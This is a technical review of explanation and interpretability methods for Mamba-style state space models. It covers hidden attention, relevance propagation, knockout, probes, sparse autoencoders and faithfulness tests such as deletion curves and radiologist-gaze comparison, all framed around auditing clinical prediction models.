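Each channel has its own table because it has its own decay rates and step sizes, although all channels in a layer share B and C before the step size is applied. Ali and colleagues compare a small image model that has 384 channels per layer with a Transformer that has three attention heads, and so three tables. *LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) gives the dimensions of a 370-million-parameter Mamba language model, which imply about 98,000 tables for a single input. Nobody can inspect that many, so every practical method has to merge them.

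### Combining channels and layers

Attention rollout, which Ali and colleagues adapted from Transformers, averages a layer's tables over all channels and adds 1 to each diagonal entry to represent the residual connection. It then multiplies the resulting matrices across layers. Suppose a network has two layers, and the table above is the average for both. Rollout gives the first entry a weight of 2.81 on the last output. Information can move from entry 1 to entry 3 in the first layer and stay there in the second, which contributes 0.72 × 2 = 1.44. It can also stay at entry 1 in the first layer and move to entry 3 in the second, which contributes 1.8 × 0.72 = 1.30. The path through entry 2 contributes the remaining 0.07.

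Many image classifiers collect their answer in an extra element called the class token. The row for this token, laid out as a grid, becomes the heat map. Rollout gives the same map for every class, so a chest X-ray model would have one map for both pneumonia and a collapsed lung.

Mamba-Attribution, or MambaAttr, makes the map specific to a class by adding gradients. In each layer, it takes the gradient of the class's logit with respect to the block's output, averages it over the channels, and multiplies it by the averaged table, entry by entry. It then sets negative results to zero, adds the diagonal and multiplies across layers as before. The block's output comes after the gate, so the gradient contains some information about gating that the table lacks.

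Both methods can lose the sign of an effect. If one channel gives the potassium result a weight of 0.72 and another gives it −0.72, their average is zero, even though both transmit the result and the next layer may use the difference between them. MambaAttr also discards negative products, so a healthy-looking area of lung that lowered the pneumonia logit could look as blank as the background.

The position of the class token also affects the map. When Ali and colleagues averaged over their whole test set, image patches near the token had more influence than distant ones. A bright area in a scan's map could reflect the token's position and not the tissue, and comparing a patient's map with the average for many patients would help to tell these apart. *Evaluating protein binding interfaces with PUMBA* (Shirali and Narasimhan, 2025) uses hidden attention in a biomedical image model that also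 has a class token in the middle, but the model ranks predicted arrangements of protein pairs and does not use patient data.

### Including the rest of the block

Hidden attention covers the selective SSM but not the convolution, SiLU or the gate. The table stays the same even if the gate blocks almost all of the SSM's output. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, add the missing parts by multiplying four matrices:

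H = G α S M

M mixes each input with its neighbours, as the convolution does. S multiplies the result by the sigmoid part of SiLU. α is the hidden attention table, and G applies the gate to each row. With G, α and S fixed at their values for this input, H reproduces a simplified channel exactly except for biases.

Wolf and colleagues measured how well the resulting maps overlapped with the outlines of objects in photographs. The full product scored 62.5% and the SSM part alone 53.2%. Leaving out only the convolution lowered the score to 50.6%, but leaving out SiLU hardly changed it. A map that outlines an object well may still misrepresent how the model used that object, but the lower scores show that the omitted components are too important to ignore.

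H still describes one channel at a time and leaves out the linear maps that combine channels. LaTIM follows each element's contribution through the gate and the final linear map, which gives a vector for every pair of positions. One version uses the vector's length as the score, so opposite signs in different channels no longer cancel just because they are averaged. However, the length doesn't show whether the contribution raised or lowered the logit. Another version does show this, by measuring how far the vector points towards the predicted word.

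SiLU makes this decomposition inexact because it is applied after the convolution has mixed neighbouring elements. If two neighbours contribute 1 each, SiLU(2) is 1.76, but applying SiLU to each and adding the results gives only 1.46. Pitorro and Treviso accept this error, which was greater in the later layers of their test model. When they continued training the model without this SiLU, the error disappeared and translation quality barely changed, from 83.4 to 83.3 on an automatic metric. A hospital training its own model could try the same change, but would have to check its effect on medical data. Holding the sigmoid factor constant, as in H, also avoids the error and needs no retraining.

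Such maps can help explain a mistake. Pitorro and Treviso asked Mamba-2 models to find the number belonging to a given key in distracting text. In one case the model answered 4612365 instead of 5661907, and the LaTIM map showed that the model had not focused on the right key. With two keys in the text, accuracy was 38% lower when the right one came first. Pitorro and Treviso warn that users may mistake these partial maps for the model's whole reasoning and overlook its biases.

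### Cutting connections

A large hidden attention weight shows that information could have passed from one step to another, but not that the prediction needed it. Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, tested whether predictions needed particular connections by setting selected weights to zero. They used 672 factual statements that every model in their main comparison completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by ___". In each run, they blocked the connections from certain words to the last token in nine consecutive layers, then measured how the probability of the right answer changed.

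Blocking the subject ("Beats Music") in the layers somewhat past the middle clearly lowered this probability in Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and the Transformer GPT-2. Llama 3 and Mistral, two newer Transformer families, showed the same pattern. But GPT-2 depended on the relation words ("is owned by") mostly in its early layers, while the Mamba models depended on them in later layers. Unlike the Mamba models, GPT-2 also relied heavily on the first token of the sentence, whatever it was.

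Endy and colleagues then divided the channels by how quickly they forget. Blocking only the slowest third had almost the same effect as blocking all the channels, while blocking the fastest third had little or no effect. The result applies to the subject's connections to the last token, and the researchers describe the analysis as correlational. In a health-record model, the slow channels would be a sensible place to look first for an old diagnosis.

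In Mamba-1, blocking the last token's connection to itself in the final nine layers raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, even when it had been low. Endy and colleagues do not explain this result, and it is hard to interpret. They tested only facts that the models already answered correctly, so the block may simply have raised the probability of whichever answer already ranked first. Blocking a connection also puts the network in a state that does not occur in normal use, so the size of the change may not match the connection's usual contribution.

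The result also depends on how many layers are cut. Cutting nine exaggerated the damage in the smallest Mamba model, where nine layers are 37.5% of the total. Cutting only one may miss information that several layers pass on together. The method also leaves the convolution and the gate intact, and it does not show what information a connection carries.

EHRMamba makes its clinical predictions from the last token, so an auditor could block the connection from an old diagnosis to that token and see whether the predicted risk changes. If it doesn't, the diagnosis may still have mattered, because an earlier layer could have copied its information to another entry.

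### Decoding the hidden state

A probe is a small model trained to predict some property from another network's internal numbers, without changing that network. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of these numbers. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) used linear probes to recover nearby tokens from the internal vectors of two Llama Transformers. At the last token of a name, the probes often failed to recover that token or the ones just before it. The Transformers' vectors are also called hidden states, but unlike an SSM's state, each belongs to a single position.

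Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, tried to recover entire texts from the final state of a pretrained Mamba model. They kept this model fixed and trained a second Mamba model to reconstruct the input from that state, including the few recent values that the convolution stores. With the 130-million-parameter model, the overlap between original and reconstruction was 98.6 out of 100 for texts of four tokens, 85.0 for 128 tokens and 66.6 for 256.

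The reconstructions omitted numbers most often, missing 50.8% of them in news texts of 256 tokens with the smallest model and 22.7% with a model of 1.4 billion parameters. They also often omitted names of organisations, and they had more errors for texts in African American Vernacular English than for their counterparts in standard American English. The types of token that Mamba tended to lose were often rare in its training data. If the same is true of health records, a model would be more likely to lose rare diagnoses than common ones, and a model trained on many laboratory values might retain numbers better than these language models did.

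The reconstructions depend on the decoder as well as on the model's memory. The decoder was a trained language model, so it could guess a missing "of" from the context but not a missing 42, which may explain part of the difference between numbers and other words. A reconstruction could also fail because the decoder had not learned to read information that was still in the state. The evidence is inconsistent on whether older tokens are lost more often, a question that matters most for long records. Hossain and colleagues write that early tokens disappeared up to six times as often as late ones, but the plot they cite is captioned as showing more errors at later positions.

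The state's numbers may be interpretable only with the right method. In a synthetic task where Mamba had to remember pairs of symbols, *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) found no clear pattern in the raw state, but translating the state into the model's vocabulary revealed the stored pairs.

### Sparse autoencoders

Unlike a probe, which tests for a property the researcher has chosen in advance, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to find recurring patterns in a network's activations. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) applied SAEs to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The version it used converts the activations into a much longer list of "features", most of them zero for any given input, and then approximately reconstructs the activations from these features. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total activity of the features. Researchers then look at the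 inputs that activate a feature and try to work out what it represents.

The source of the activations matters. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) used the vectors that pass between Mamba's blocks, which do not directly show what the recurrent state has stored. Its SAE had 12,288 features for Mamba and 32,768 for the Transformer, so differences between the two might reflect the number of features rather than the architecture. Features taken from the recurrent state could be quite different. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) suggests that they may represent conditions lasting many steps, whereas a language model's features often represent single words. In a health record, such a condition might be a course of dialysis.

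In the preprint *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) trained an SAE on the state and tested whether its features could replace the model's own updates. In the models he studied, each head's state is a matrix, and every token adds an update to it. He replaced one update with the feature that was most active at that point and compared the result with deleting the update. Replacement kept the model's output closer to the original than deletion did in 92.4% of cases in Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer related to Mamba-2, and in 88.1% of cases in a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 model. His formula for predicting a feature's effect on the logits worked well for Gated DeltaNet but failed for Mamba-2. His attempts to steer Mamba-2's text by editing the state also failed.

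Two of Young's other results for Gated DeltaNet give auditors reason for caution. In one head, he identified 222 features that resembled the model's own updates. Deleting every update where one of these was active made the model's predictions worse by only 0.005 bits per token, while random updates of the same size made them worse by 0.226 bits. The features were present in the state and could replace real updates, but the model's predictions hardly depended on them in that head, perhaps because other heads held the same information. When Young trained the SAE again from a different random start, he found similar numbers of each type of feature, but fewer than 1% of the individual features matched. A feature that seems to represent "diabetes" in one audit might therefore be missing from the next, even though the clinical model has not changed.

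### Would an old diagnosis still be there?

None of these probing, knockout and SAE experiments used a clinical model. One could test whether a health-record SSM's state still encodes a diagnosis five years later by running the model to that point, saving its state, and training a linear probe to separate patients who had the diagnosis from those who did not. The probe would need testing on new patients.

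How much of a diagnosis remains in the model's state depends more on the number of entries since the diagnosis than on the number of years. If a channel keeps 99% of its state at every entry, 67% of the original signal remains after 40 entries and 0.7% after 500. The state could therefore retain more of a ten-year-old diagnosis for a patient with few hospital visits than of last week's diagnosis for a patient in intensive care. Even 0.7% might be enough for a probe, which can amplify a weak signal, provided that later entries have not obscured it.

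A probe that detects diabetes from the model's internal state might be responding to a related entry in the record instead of the original diagnosis. For example, patients with diabetes often receive metformin, and the probe could be detecting the drug. To check this, the auditor can delete the diabetes code from the record, run the model again and apply the same probe. If the probe still detects diabetes, the information comes at least partly from other entries.

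Even if the state contains the diagnosis, the prediction need not depend on it. Suppose the state has two numbers, the second of which records diabetes perfectly, and the layer reads them with C = (1, 0). A probe would detect diabetes every time, but changing the second number would have no effect on the layer's output at that step. Because C depends on the current entry, it might give the second number zero weight at a routine visit and a nonzero weight when a glucose result arrives. To test whether the prediction depends on the diagnosis, the auditor would have to replace the second number with its value from a similar patient without diabetes, let the model continue, and see whether the predicted risk changes. In a real model the information is probably spread over many numbers and layers, and replacing only some of them can produce a combination that no patient's record would cause.

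## How can one tell whether an explanation is faithful?

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model used to make its prediction, whether or not a clinician finds it plausible. Researchers test this by changing the input and observing the output, because they have no list of what the model used to check the explanation against. If an explanation ranks one laboratory result as the most important entry in a patient's record, replacing that result should change the prediction more than replacing any other entry.

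### The deletion test

The deletion test, which image researchers call pixel flipping, applies this idea to the whole ranking.

1. Rank the inputs from most to least relevant.
2. Replace them one after another with a neutral value, most relevant first, and record the logit each time. With a good ranking, it falls early.
3. Start again from the complete input and replace the least relevant first. The logit should now stay high for longer.
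4. Compute the area under each curve and take the difference, ΔA = A(least relevant first) − A(most relevant first).

Suppose a record has five entries and the logit is the sum of their contributions: 2 for a potassium result, 1 for a creatinine result, 0.5 for a drug code, 0 for a routine visit and −0.5 for a normal ECG. A correct explanation ranks them in this order.

| Entries replaced | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
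|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, most relevant first | 3 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Logit, least relevant first | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

If the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, each step is 0.2 wide. The areas are 0.3 and 2.7, so ΔA is 2.4. An explanation that swapped the potassium result with the routine visit would have an area of 1.5 in both directions and a ΔA of 0. Random rankings also have an average ΔA of 0, because every order is as likely as its reverse.

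ΔA depends only on the order of the scores. Multiplying every score by 100 would not change it, so the test cannot detect a failure of conservation. ΔA is also measured in logits, which makes values from different models hard to compare. Kakati and Puhan rank pixels by the absolute size of their scores, so an input that strongly lowers the logit counts as important. With that rule, even perfect scores in the five-entry example would give a ΔA of at most 2.2.

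Some studies also run the test backwards, starting from a fully replaced input and restoring the most relevant parts first. This produces the same partly replaced inputs as deleting the least relevant parts first, so it adds no information if the replacement value is the same. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues therefore report only deletion for images.

The earlier toy record, in which a drug code makes the layer retain a potassium result, shows how coarse the test can be. Its logit of 1.98 falls to 0 when the potassium value is replaced with a normal one, and to 0.27 when the drug code is removed. MambaLRP and MambaLIFT have the same ΔA of 0.135 because they both rank potassium first, although only MambaLIFT assigns any credit to the drug code. Integrated Gradients ranks the drug code first and has a ΔA of −0.135.

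Adding a third entry that the layer ignores can reveal the difference. MambaLIFT still ranks the drug code second, and its ΔA is 0.75. MambaLRP gives the drug code and the ignored entry the same score, and if the tie is broken in favor of the ignored entry, its ΔA is only 0.18.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Halfway through a deletion test on a photograph, half of the pixels are a uniform grey. The model was not trained on such pictures, so its logit may fall because the evidence has gone or because the picture is strange, and a single curve cannot separate the two. Taking the difference between two curves helps, since both orders replace the same number of pixels at each step, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues chose ΔA partly for this reason. This does not fully correct the problem, because one order may replace a compact patch and the other scattered dots, which can disturb the model to different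 degrees.

When a deletion test replaces an entry with a filler value, a selective SSM layer computes a step size from the filler too. A filler that looks neutral to a person could make the layer discard its state. The logit would then fall because the filler erased earlier evidence, but the fall would be attributed to the replaced entry. Retraining the model on partly deleted inputs would bring them within its training distribution, but the test results would then apply to the retrained model, not the one the hospital uses.

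### The 2024 benchmark

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared MambaLRP with seven alternatives, including random rankings, on four text collections and the ImageNet photographs. One text collection consists of short biographies of people in five medical occupations, so it contains medical vocabulary but no patient data. For images, they used Vim-S, a small Vision Mamba model, and replaced pixels with zeros in steps of 10%. The table gives ΔA for some of the models.

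| Method | Medical biographies, 130M | Medical biographies, 1.4B | Emotions in tweets, 1.4B | Photographs, Vim-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.044 | −0.014 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.200 | −0.634 | −0.409 | 0.041 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.661 | −2.300 | −1.852 | 0.121 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.296 | 1.065 | 2.010 | 0.328 |
| Attention rollout | 2.228 | 1.076 | 1.483 | 0.714 |
| MambaAttr | 3.126 | 3.006 | 4.706 | 0.792 |
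| LRP without the Mamba repairs | 2.217 | 3.456 | 5.199 | 0.647 |
| MambaLRP | 3.906 | 4.234 | 5.397 | 1.878 |

MambaLRP came first in every test, but its lead varied. On photographs its ΔA was more than twice that of the next method, while on tweets it was only 4% ahead of LRP without the Mamba repairs. SmoothGrad did fairly well on the smaller biography model but much worse than random on the larger one, where the inputs it ranked lowest tended to matter most. A method that passes on one model may therefore fail on a larger model of the same design and task, so an auditor would have to repeat the test on the model the hospital intends to use.

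The paper's appendix contains a second set of image scores, which gives MambaLRP a ΔA of 4.715 on ImageNet with Vim-S. The film-review score is 1.978 in both the main text and the appendix. The image test must have differed in some way between the two, so the 4.715 is not comparable with the other methods' scores in the table above.

To see which of the three repairs mattered, the researchers left them out one at a time.

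| Repairs applied | Film reviews | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.978 | 1.878 |
| All but SiLU | 1.943 | 1.794 |
| All but the gate | 1.721 | 1.372 |
| All but the selective SSM | 0.577 | 0.453 |

The SSM repair was by far the most important, although it ignores any effect an input has through selection. The unrepaired gradient measured these effects so badly that ignoring them gave a better ranking, but they may still be important to the model.

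The gate results also show that conserving relevance does not guarantee faithfulness. Treating the whole gate as a constant conserves relevance, yet it gave a ΔA of 1.577 on film reviews, less than the 1.721 obtained with no gate repair. MambaLRP's even split, which also conserves relevance, reached 1.978.

There are reasons to be cautious about the exact margins. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues wrote their own versions of the two attention methods for language models because no code was available. They also measured changes in the logit, whereas Ali and colleagues, who devised the attention methods, tracked accuracy. Accuracy changes only when another class overtakes the right one, so it does not reflect a gradual loss of confidence.

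### MambaLIFT against MambaLRP

Kakati and Puhan ran a more careful comparison on two sizes of the image model VMamba. They tuned the settings of both methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, then tested the methods with those settings on another 1,000. They replaced pixels with the average colour.

| Method | Smaller VMamba | Larger VMamba |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.010 | 0.013 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.117 | −0.060 |
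| Integrated Gradients, average-colour reference | 0.420 | 0.488 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.359 | 1.068 |
| Integrated Gradients, noise references | 2.539 | 2.684 |
| MambaLRP | 3.876 | 3.716 |
| MambaLIFT | 4.160 | 3.810 |

MambaLIFT was ahead on both models, with 95% confidence intervals for the difference of 0.22 to 0.35 on the smaller model and 0.03 to 0.16 on the larger. The advantage nearly disappeared when the replacement was a blurred copy of the image instead of the average colour, with intervals of 0.003 to 0.118 on the smaller model and −0.029 to 0.087 on the larger. Kakati and Puhan had decided beforehand to treat differences within 0.10 as equivalent, and the result on the larger model met that criterion. For the smaller model, they concluded only that MambaLIFT was not inferior.

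The tuning results suggest that the choice of reference contributed as much as the new rules for selection. On the tuning images, MambaLIFT reached 4.10 with noise references but no more than 3.83 with an average-colour reference, slightly below MambaLRP's best of 3.85. Integrated Gradients gained even more from noise references, as the table shows, so its weak result in the 2024 benchmark may be due as much to the reference as to the method.

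Adjusting the convolution layers to emphasise contributions of the same sign as the output had an even larger effect, raising MambaLRP's score on the smaller VMamba from 1.89 to 3.85. In the appendix of the MambaLRP paper, the same kind of adjustment raised the Vim-S score only from 4.684 to 4.715.

These results make it unsafe to call MambaLRP the most faithful method for Mamba models in general, but they don't establish MambaLIFT as its successor. MambaLIFT's lead was small and depended on which replacement was used, and the method is much slower. Each comparison also comes from the inventors of the method that won it. With both replacements, though, MambaLIFT and MambaLRP rank pixels much better than Integrated Gradients does on VMamba, even when Integrated Gradients uses the same noise references.

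A method with a good average ΔA can still fail on individual images. MambaLRP's ΔA was above zero for 99.7% of photographs on both models. Integrated Gradients with the average-colour reference had a ΔA above zero for only 58%, so for about two images in five its ranking was no better than the reverse ranking. An auditor reporting ΔA for a clinical model should give this percentage as well as the mean, because a clinician looks at one patient's map at a time.

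### Conservation plots

A conservation plot has one point per example, with the sum of the relevance scores on one axis and the model's output on the other. If relevance is conserved, all the points lie on the diagonal. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues drew such plots for film reviews and photographs. The points for Gradient × Input were far from the line. Those for MambaLRP were close to it, and biases accounted for the remaining gap.

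Kakati and Puhan summarised the distance from the diagonal with an R² value, which is 1 if every point lies on the line and negative if the relevance sums estimate the outputs worse than the average output would. MambaLIFT scored 1.000 on both VMamba models, while MambaLRP scored −32.8 on the smaller and −38.6 on the larger. The two methods explain different quantities, so their scores are not directly comparable. Still, MambaLRP ranked pixels almost as well as MambaLIFT while falling far short of conservation on these models. By contrast, Integrated Gradients produces scores that add up in theory, but it ranked pixels poorly with an average-colour reference.

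Maps that conserve relevance can still disagree on real images, as in the toy record. Kakati and Puhan tried three rules for passing relevance back through the hidden state, using the layer's actual retention, its retention for the reference input, or the midpoint of the two. All three conserved total relevance. Maps from the actual-retention rule had a rank correlation of 0.94 with those from the midpoint rule, but maps from the reference-retention rule had a correlation of only 0.54 with them. In a patient record, the choice of rule could shift relevance between old and recent events without changing the total.

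A conservation plot is therefore most useful for finding errors in the code, though some won't show up in it. Kakati and Puhan deliberately introduced four faults into their program. One was a wrong SiLU derivative that affected only values identical in the input and the reference. Relevance was still conserved, but the fault showed up when they moved the reference very close to the input, where MambaLIFT's multipliers should approach the ordinary gradient.

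### Randomising the model

A parameter-randomisation test checks whether a map depends on what the model learned. The auditor replaces the trained weights with random numbers, usually one layer at a time starting from the output, and recomputes the map after each change. If the map hardly changes, it does not reflect what the model learned in those weights. A method that only traced the edges in an X-ray would fail, even though an outline of the heart and ribs can look like a sensible explanation. The deliberate faults in the MambaLIFT study had a different purpose, because they damaged the explanation method, not the model.

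Older inputs still tend to have less influence in a state space layer with random weights, so a map may favour the most recent entries both before and after randomisation just because of the architecture. The auditor could subtract the average relevance at each position before comparing the maps. The auditor could also randomise only the weights that compute the step size. If the map stayed the same while the predictions changed, the explanation would be missing the model's use of selection.

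Passing this test is a minimum requirement. A method could respond to every change in the weights and still rank the inputs wrongly.

### Placing the evidence in advance

In a needle-in-a-haystack test, the researcher hides a piece of information in a long irrelevant text and asks the model to retrieve it. Because the researcher knows where the information is, they can check the relevance map against its location. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues hid a passkey at eleven depths in texts of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, and asked a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters to complete a sentence stating it. They measured explanation-based retrieval accuracy, which is based on whether the most relevant tokens coincide with the passkey's position. They used the top two tokens because the most relevant token was usually the one immediately before the answer.

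In one text, the passkey was 6300, but an earlier sentence mentioned a room with the same number. The model completed the passkey correctly, but MambaLRP assigned the relevance to the room number. This would have counted as a success if measured by retrieval accuracy alone. Similarly, a clinical model could correctly report a patient's penicillin allergy while relying on a relative's history.

The measure tests the model and the explanation together. If relevance falls in the wrong place, either the model used the wrong evidence or the map is unfaithful. Changing the room number to 6400 and running the model again would help show which. If the answer changed too, the map would be correct that the model had used the room number.

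The distribution of relevance across the input is also easy to overinterpret without checking the model's output. The same researchers compared how far back different models drew on text of up to 8,192 tokens. The Transformer Llama-2 appeared to use the whole input more evenly than Mamba or Llama-3, but it was producing nonsense beyond the 4,096 tokens for which it had been trained, and much of its relevance lay on line breaks and start-of-text markers. Mamba's relevance was concentrated on the last few tokens, but some also fell on meaningful tokens much further back.

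### Neutral values for ECGs and patient records

The published deletion tests on Mamba use words or photographs, so their replacement values do not carry over to clinical signals. Choosing replacement values is similar to choosing a reference input, but a deletion test replaces many different subsets of the data, and each resulting input should be plausible.

For an ECG, the first decision is what to remove. Setting single voltage samples to zero would leave sharp spikes that do not occur in real heartbeats, and the short convolution in a Mamba block would respond to them. Removing a whole wave and joining its ends with a smooth line is less disruptive, but a missing wave can itself be diagnostic, as an absent P wave is in atrial fibrillation. Substituting the same wave from a normal beat of the same length avoids that problem, and the test then measures the effect of making the wave normal.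 Edits must also be consistent across leads. Limb leads I, II and III satisfy II = I + III, so editing only one of them creates a physically impossible recording.

An auditor can test an explanation by deleting or replacing entries in a patient record. Deletion shortens the record, so an SSM forgets less of what came before the deleted entries. Removing 100 routine entries could leave an old diagnosis much stronger in the state and raise the logit sharply, so the test would show a large effect even if the model had made no other use of those entries. Replacement preserves the record's length. The replacements can be routine entries, but a hundred identical visits would be unusual, so it is better to draw them from similar patients' records.

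Related entries, such as a diabetes code and a metformin prescription, can give the model similar information, so removing only one may not change the prediction. The auditor can remove both together and compare the effect with that of removing each separately.

No published comparison on clinical SSMs supports any of these choices. Changing the replacement from average colour to blur erased most of MambaLIFT's lead on photographs, so a clinical test should use at least two plausible replacements. If the methods' ranking changes with the replacement, the auditor has no basis for calling one more faithful.

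### Comparing maps with a radiologist's gaze

A different kind of evaluation compares the map with where a person looks. Stefani and colleagues did this for a convolutional network (ResNet-50), a Vision Transformer and a Vision Mamba model. They used photographs of birds, pictures of faces, and 1,083 chest X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR collection, labelled normal, pneumonia or congestive heart failure. Eye trackers had recorded the gaze of 25 people without bird expertise looking at the birds, 20 people looking at the faces and a single radiologist reading the X-rays. The models were not trained on the gaze data.

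To compare the maps, the researchers set negative relevance to zero, rescaled each map so that its values added up to 1, and computed three measures. Jensen–Shannon similarity runs from 0 for maps with no common area to 1 for identical maps. Chi-square similarity runs from −1 to 1 and also measures how much of the total the maps share. Pearson correlation measures whether bright and dark areas coincide, with 0 meaning no linear relation. These are the results for the 107 test X-rays.

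| Model and method | Accuracy | Jensen–Shannon | Chi-square | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 78.5% | 0.545 | 0.265 | 0.152 |
| ResNet-50, Score-CAM | 78.5% | 0.737 | 0.734 | 0.352 |
| Vision Transformer, LRP | 81.3% | 0.482 | 0.085 | 0.162 |
| Vision Mamba, MambaLRP | 63.6% | 0.821 | 0.874 | −0.011 |

Vision Mamba's maps agreed best with the radiologist by the first two measures, but their correlation was practically zero. Stefani and colleagues conclude that the maps highlight the right regions but that their intensities are uninformative. They argue that two maps can cover the same region with unrelated intensities, so that overlap approaches 1 while correlation approaches 0.

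A small example suggests a less favourable reading. Suppose the four quarters of an X-ray have relevance of 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2 and gaze of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The Jensen–Shannon similarity is 0.99, the chi-square similarity is 0.96 and the correlation is 0. The similarities are high because both maps are nearly flat, not because they highlight the same place. If both maps had favoured the lungs over the rest of the image, the correlation would normally have been positive. High similarity without correlation can also arise when a map has an even background and a few bright points that contribute little to the total, which would fit the researchers' description of the Mamba maps as highly localised. Scoring a uniform map against the same gaze data would show how much of the 0.821 comes from the background.

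Other details weaken the result. MambaLRP's chi-square similarity was 0.734 on the training X-rays, well below the 0.874 on the test images. The researchers suspect numerical problems in the relevance rule, which treats the gate as a constant. That variant did worse in the original MambaLRP tests. Vision Mamba's agreement with human gaze was highest on the task where it made the most mistakes and lowest on birds and faces (Jensen–Shannon similarities of 0.341 and 0.364), although it classified 84% and 97% of those images correctly.

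Comparing an explanation with the radiologist's gaze measures only its plausibility, or how right it looks to a person, even if the match is perfect. The gaze recording is the same whichever model is examined, so a program that ignored the model and always returned the radiologist's gaze would get a perfect score. The two ResNet-50 rows explain the same network's predictions using Grad-CAM and Score-CAM, and the gaze scores do not show which explanation is more faithful.

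Gaze agreement can also favour the wrong explanation. The hypothetical pneumonia model relies on the portable machine's mark, so a faithful map would highlight the corner of the X-ray and match the radiologist's gaze poorly. An unfaithful map that highlights the lungs would match it better, and choosing that map would hide the fault that the audit was meant to find. The Vision Mamba model misclassified 39 of the 107 test X-rays, and there is little reason to expect a faithful explanation of those errors to resemble an expert's reading.

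Gaze is also an inexact record of a radiologist's reasons. Radiologists look at healthy areas to rule out disease, and a long look may mean that a region was hard to interpret. Stefani and colleagues say that they are not ranking models by their resemblance to people. Their study had only one reader, so it cannot show how much two radiologists would differ. Gaze data become more useful once an explanation map has passed deletion tests that use more than one replacement for the deleted areas. Images where such a map and the radiologist disagree are good places to start looking for a shortcut.

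## How are shortcuts found, and can they be removed?

A heatmap could highlight the corner of one X-ray because the image is odd, the explanation method is poor or the model is using a shortcut. An auditor can work through six steps to find out which.

1. Explain many predictions, not just a few striking ones.
2. Group or average the explanations to find patterns that recur.
3. State the suspected shortcut precisely enough to test it, for example "the model predicts pneumonia when the portable machine's mark is present".
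4. Change only that feature and see whether the prediction changes.
5. Correct the model or its training data.
6. Retest on data where the feature no longer predicts the label.

Most of the evidence on these steps comes from image classifiers and speech models that are not SSMs.

### Clustering heatmaps

Thousands of heatmaps are too many to inspect by eye, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to group them. SpRAy scores the similarity of each pair of heatmaps and collects the scores in a matrix S. It then computes L = I − D⁻¹S, where the diagonal matrix D holds each heatmap's total similarity to the others. If the heatmaps fall into distinct groups, L has one eigenvalue close to zero for each group, and the remaining eigenvalues are clearly larger.

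Suppose two X-ray heatmaps highlight the corner and two highlight the lungs. The similarity is 0.9 within each pair and 0.1 between maps from different pairs. If we leave out each map's similarity to itself, the eigenvalues of L are 0, 0.36, 1.82 and 1.82. The jump after the second eigenvalue suggests the model has two strategies. The matching eigenvectors give each map a few coordinates, which an ordinary clustering program can use to separate the groups.

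SpRAy produced four clusters for the older classifier, a Fisher vector model that relied on source tags in horse pictures. One cluster contained heatmaps of horses and riders, another showed hurdles and similar surroundings, and the other two showed the tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide pictures. SpRAy also revealed that the neural network used image padding to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers had missed this when they checked heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand, but found it after seeing a large jump in the eigenvalues for "aeroplane".

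SpRAy did much worse in a harder test. For *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) trained a convolutional network, ResNet-18, on nine small image sets with known shortcuts. One task was to detect breast cancer in tissue images from two hospitals whose images differ in colour. In eight of the sets, at least one combination of class and shortcut had only ten examples among 1,000 images.

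They obtained usable clusters for five of the nine sets, but in one set of faces, only 6 of the 30 images that SpRAy assigned to a rare group belonged there. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they usually drew the boundaries by hand on two-dimensional plots. They also knew which shortcut they were looking for, which a hospital would not. In one version of the tissue data, SpRAy separated the images by whether they had a black bar, not by colour, which was the planned shortcut. The bar happened to occur only in healthy tissue, so it was a possible shortcut too.

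Patient records need an extra step before clustering. The corner of an X-ray is always in the same place, but the tenth entry in one record is unrelated to the tenth entry in another. An auditor could add up the relevance for each type of code and cluster those totals, but this would lose the order of events.

### Averaging over heartbeats

Heartbeats repeat, so researchers can line up explanations of ECGs and average them. *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* (Wagner, Mehari and colleagues, 2024) did this for two convolutional networks, a small one modelled on LeNet and a larger XResNet. It used PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 ECGs from 18,869 patients.

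For every moment in each of the 12 leads, a separate network estimated the probability that the moment belonged to each of 24 segments of the heartbeat, such as the P wave. The researchers multiplied the attribution at each moment by these probabilities and added up the results for each lead and segment. This gave every ECG a table of 12 leads by 24 segments, whatever the patient's heart rate, so the researchers could average the tables over patients with the same diagnosis.

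Before averaging, the researchers checked which attribution methods assign relevance to the correct part of the ECG. They trained the same architectures to report the height of a given wave in each lead, because the correct part is known for this task. For example, the reported height of the T wave in one lead should depend on the T wave in that lead. Saliency maps, which use the size of the gradient and ignore its sign, did best. Most of the other methods, including Grad-CAM, the most popular one for ECGs, did not concentrate relevance on the right part of the heartbeat. This ranking may not hold for SSMs. Plain gradient methods did badly in several of the MambaLRP tests, so anyone auditing an S4 or Mamba model for ECGs would have to repeat the check.

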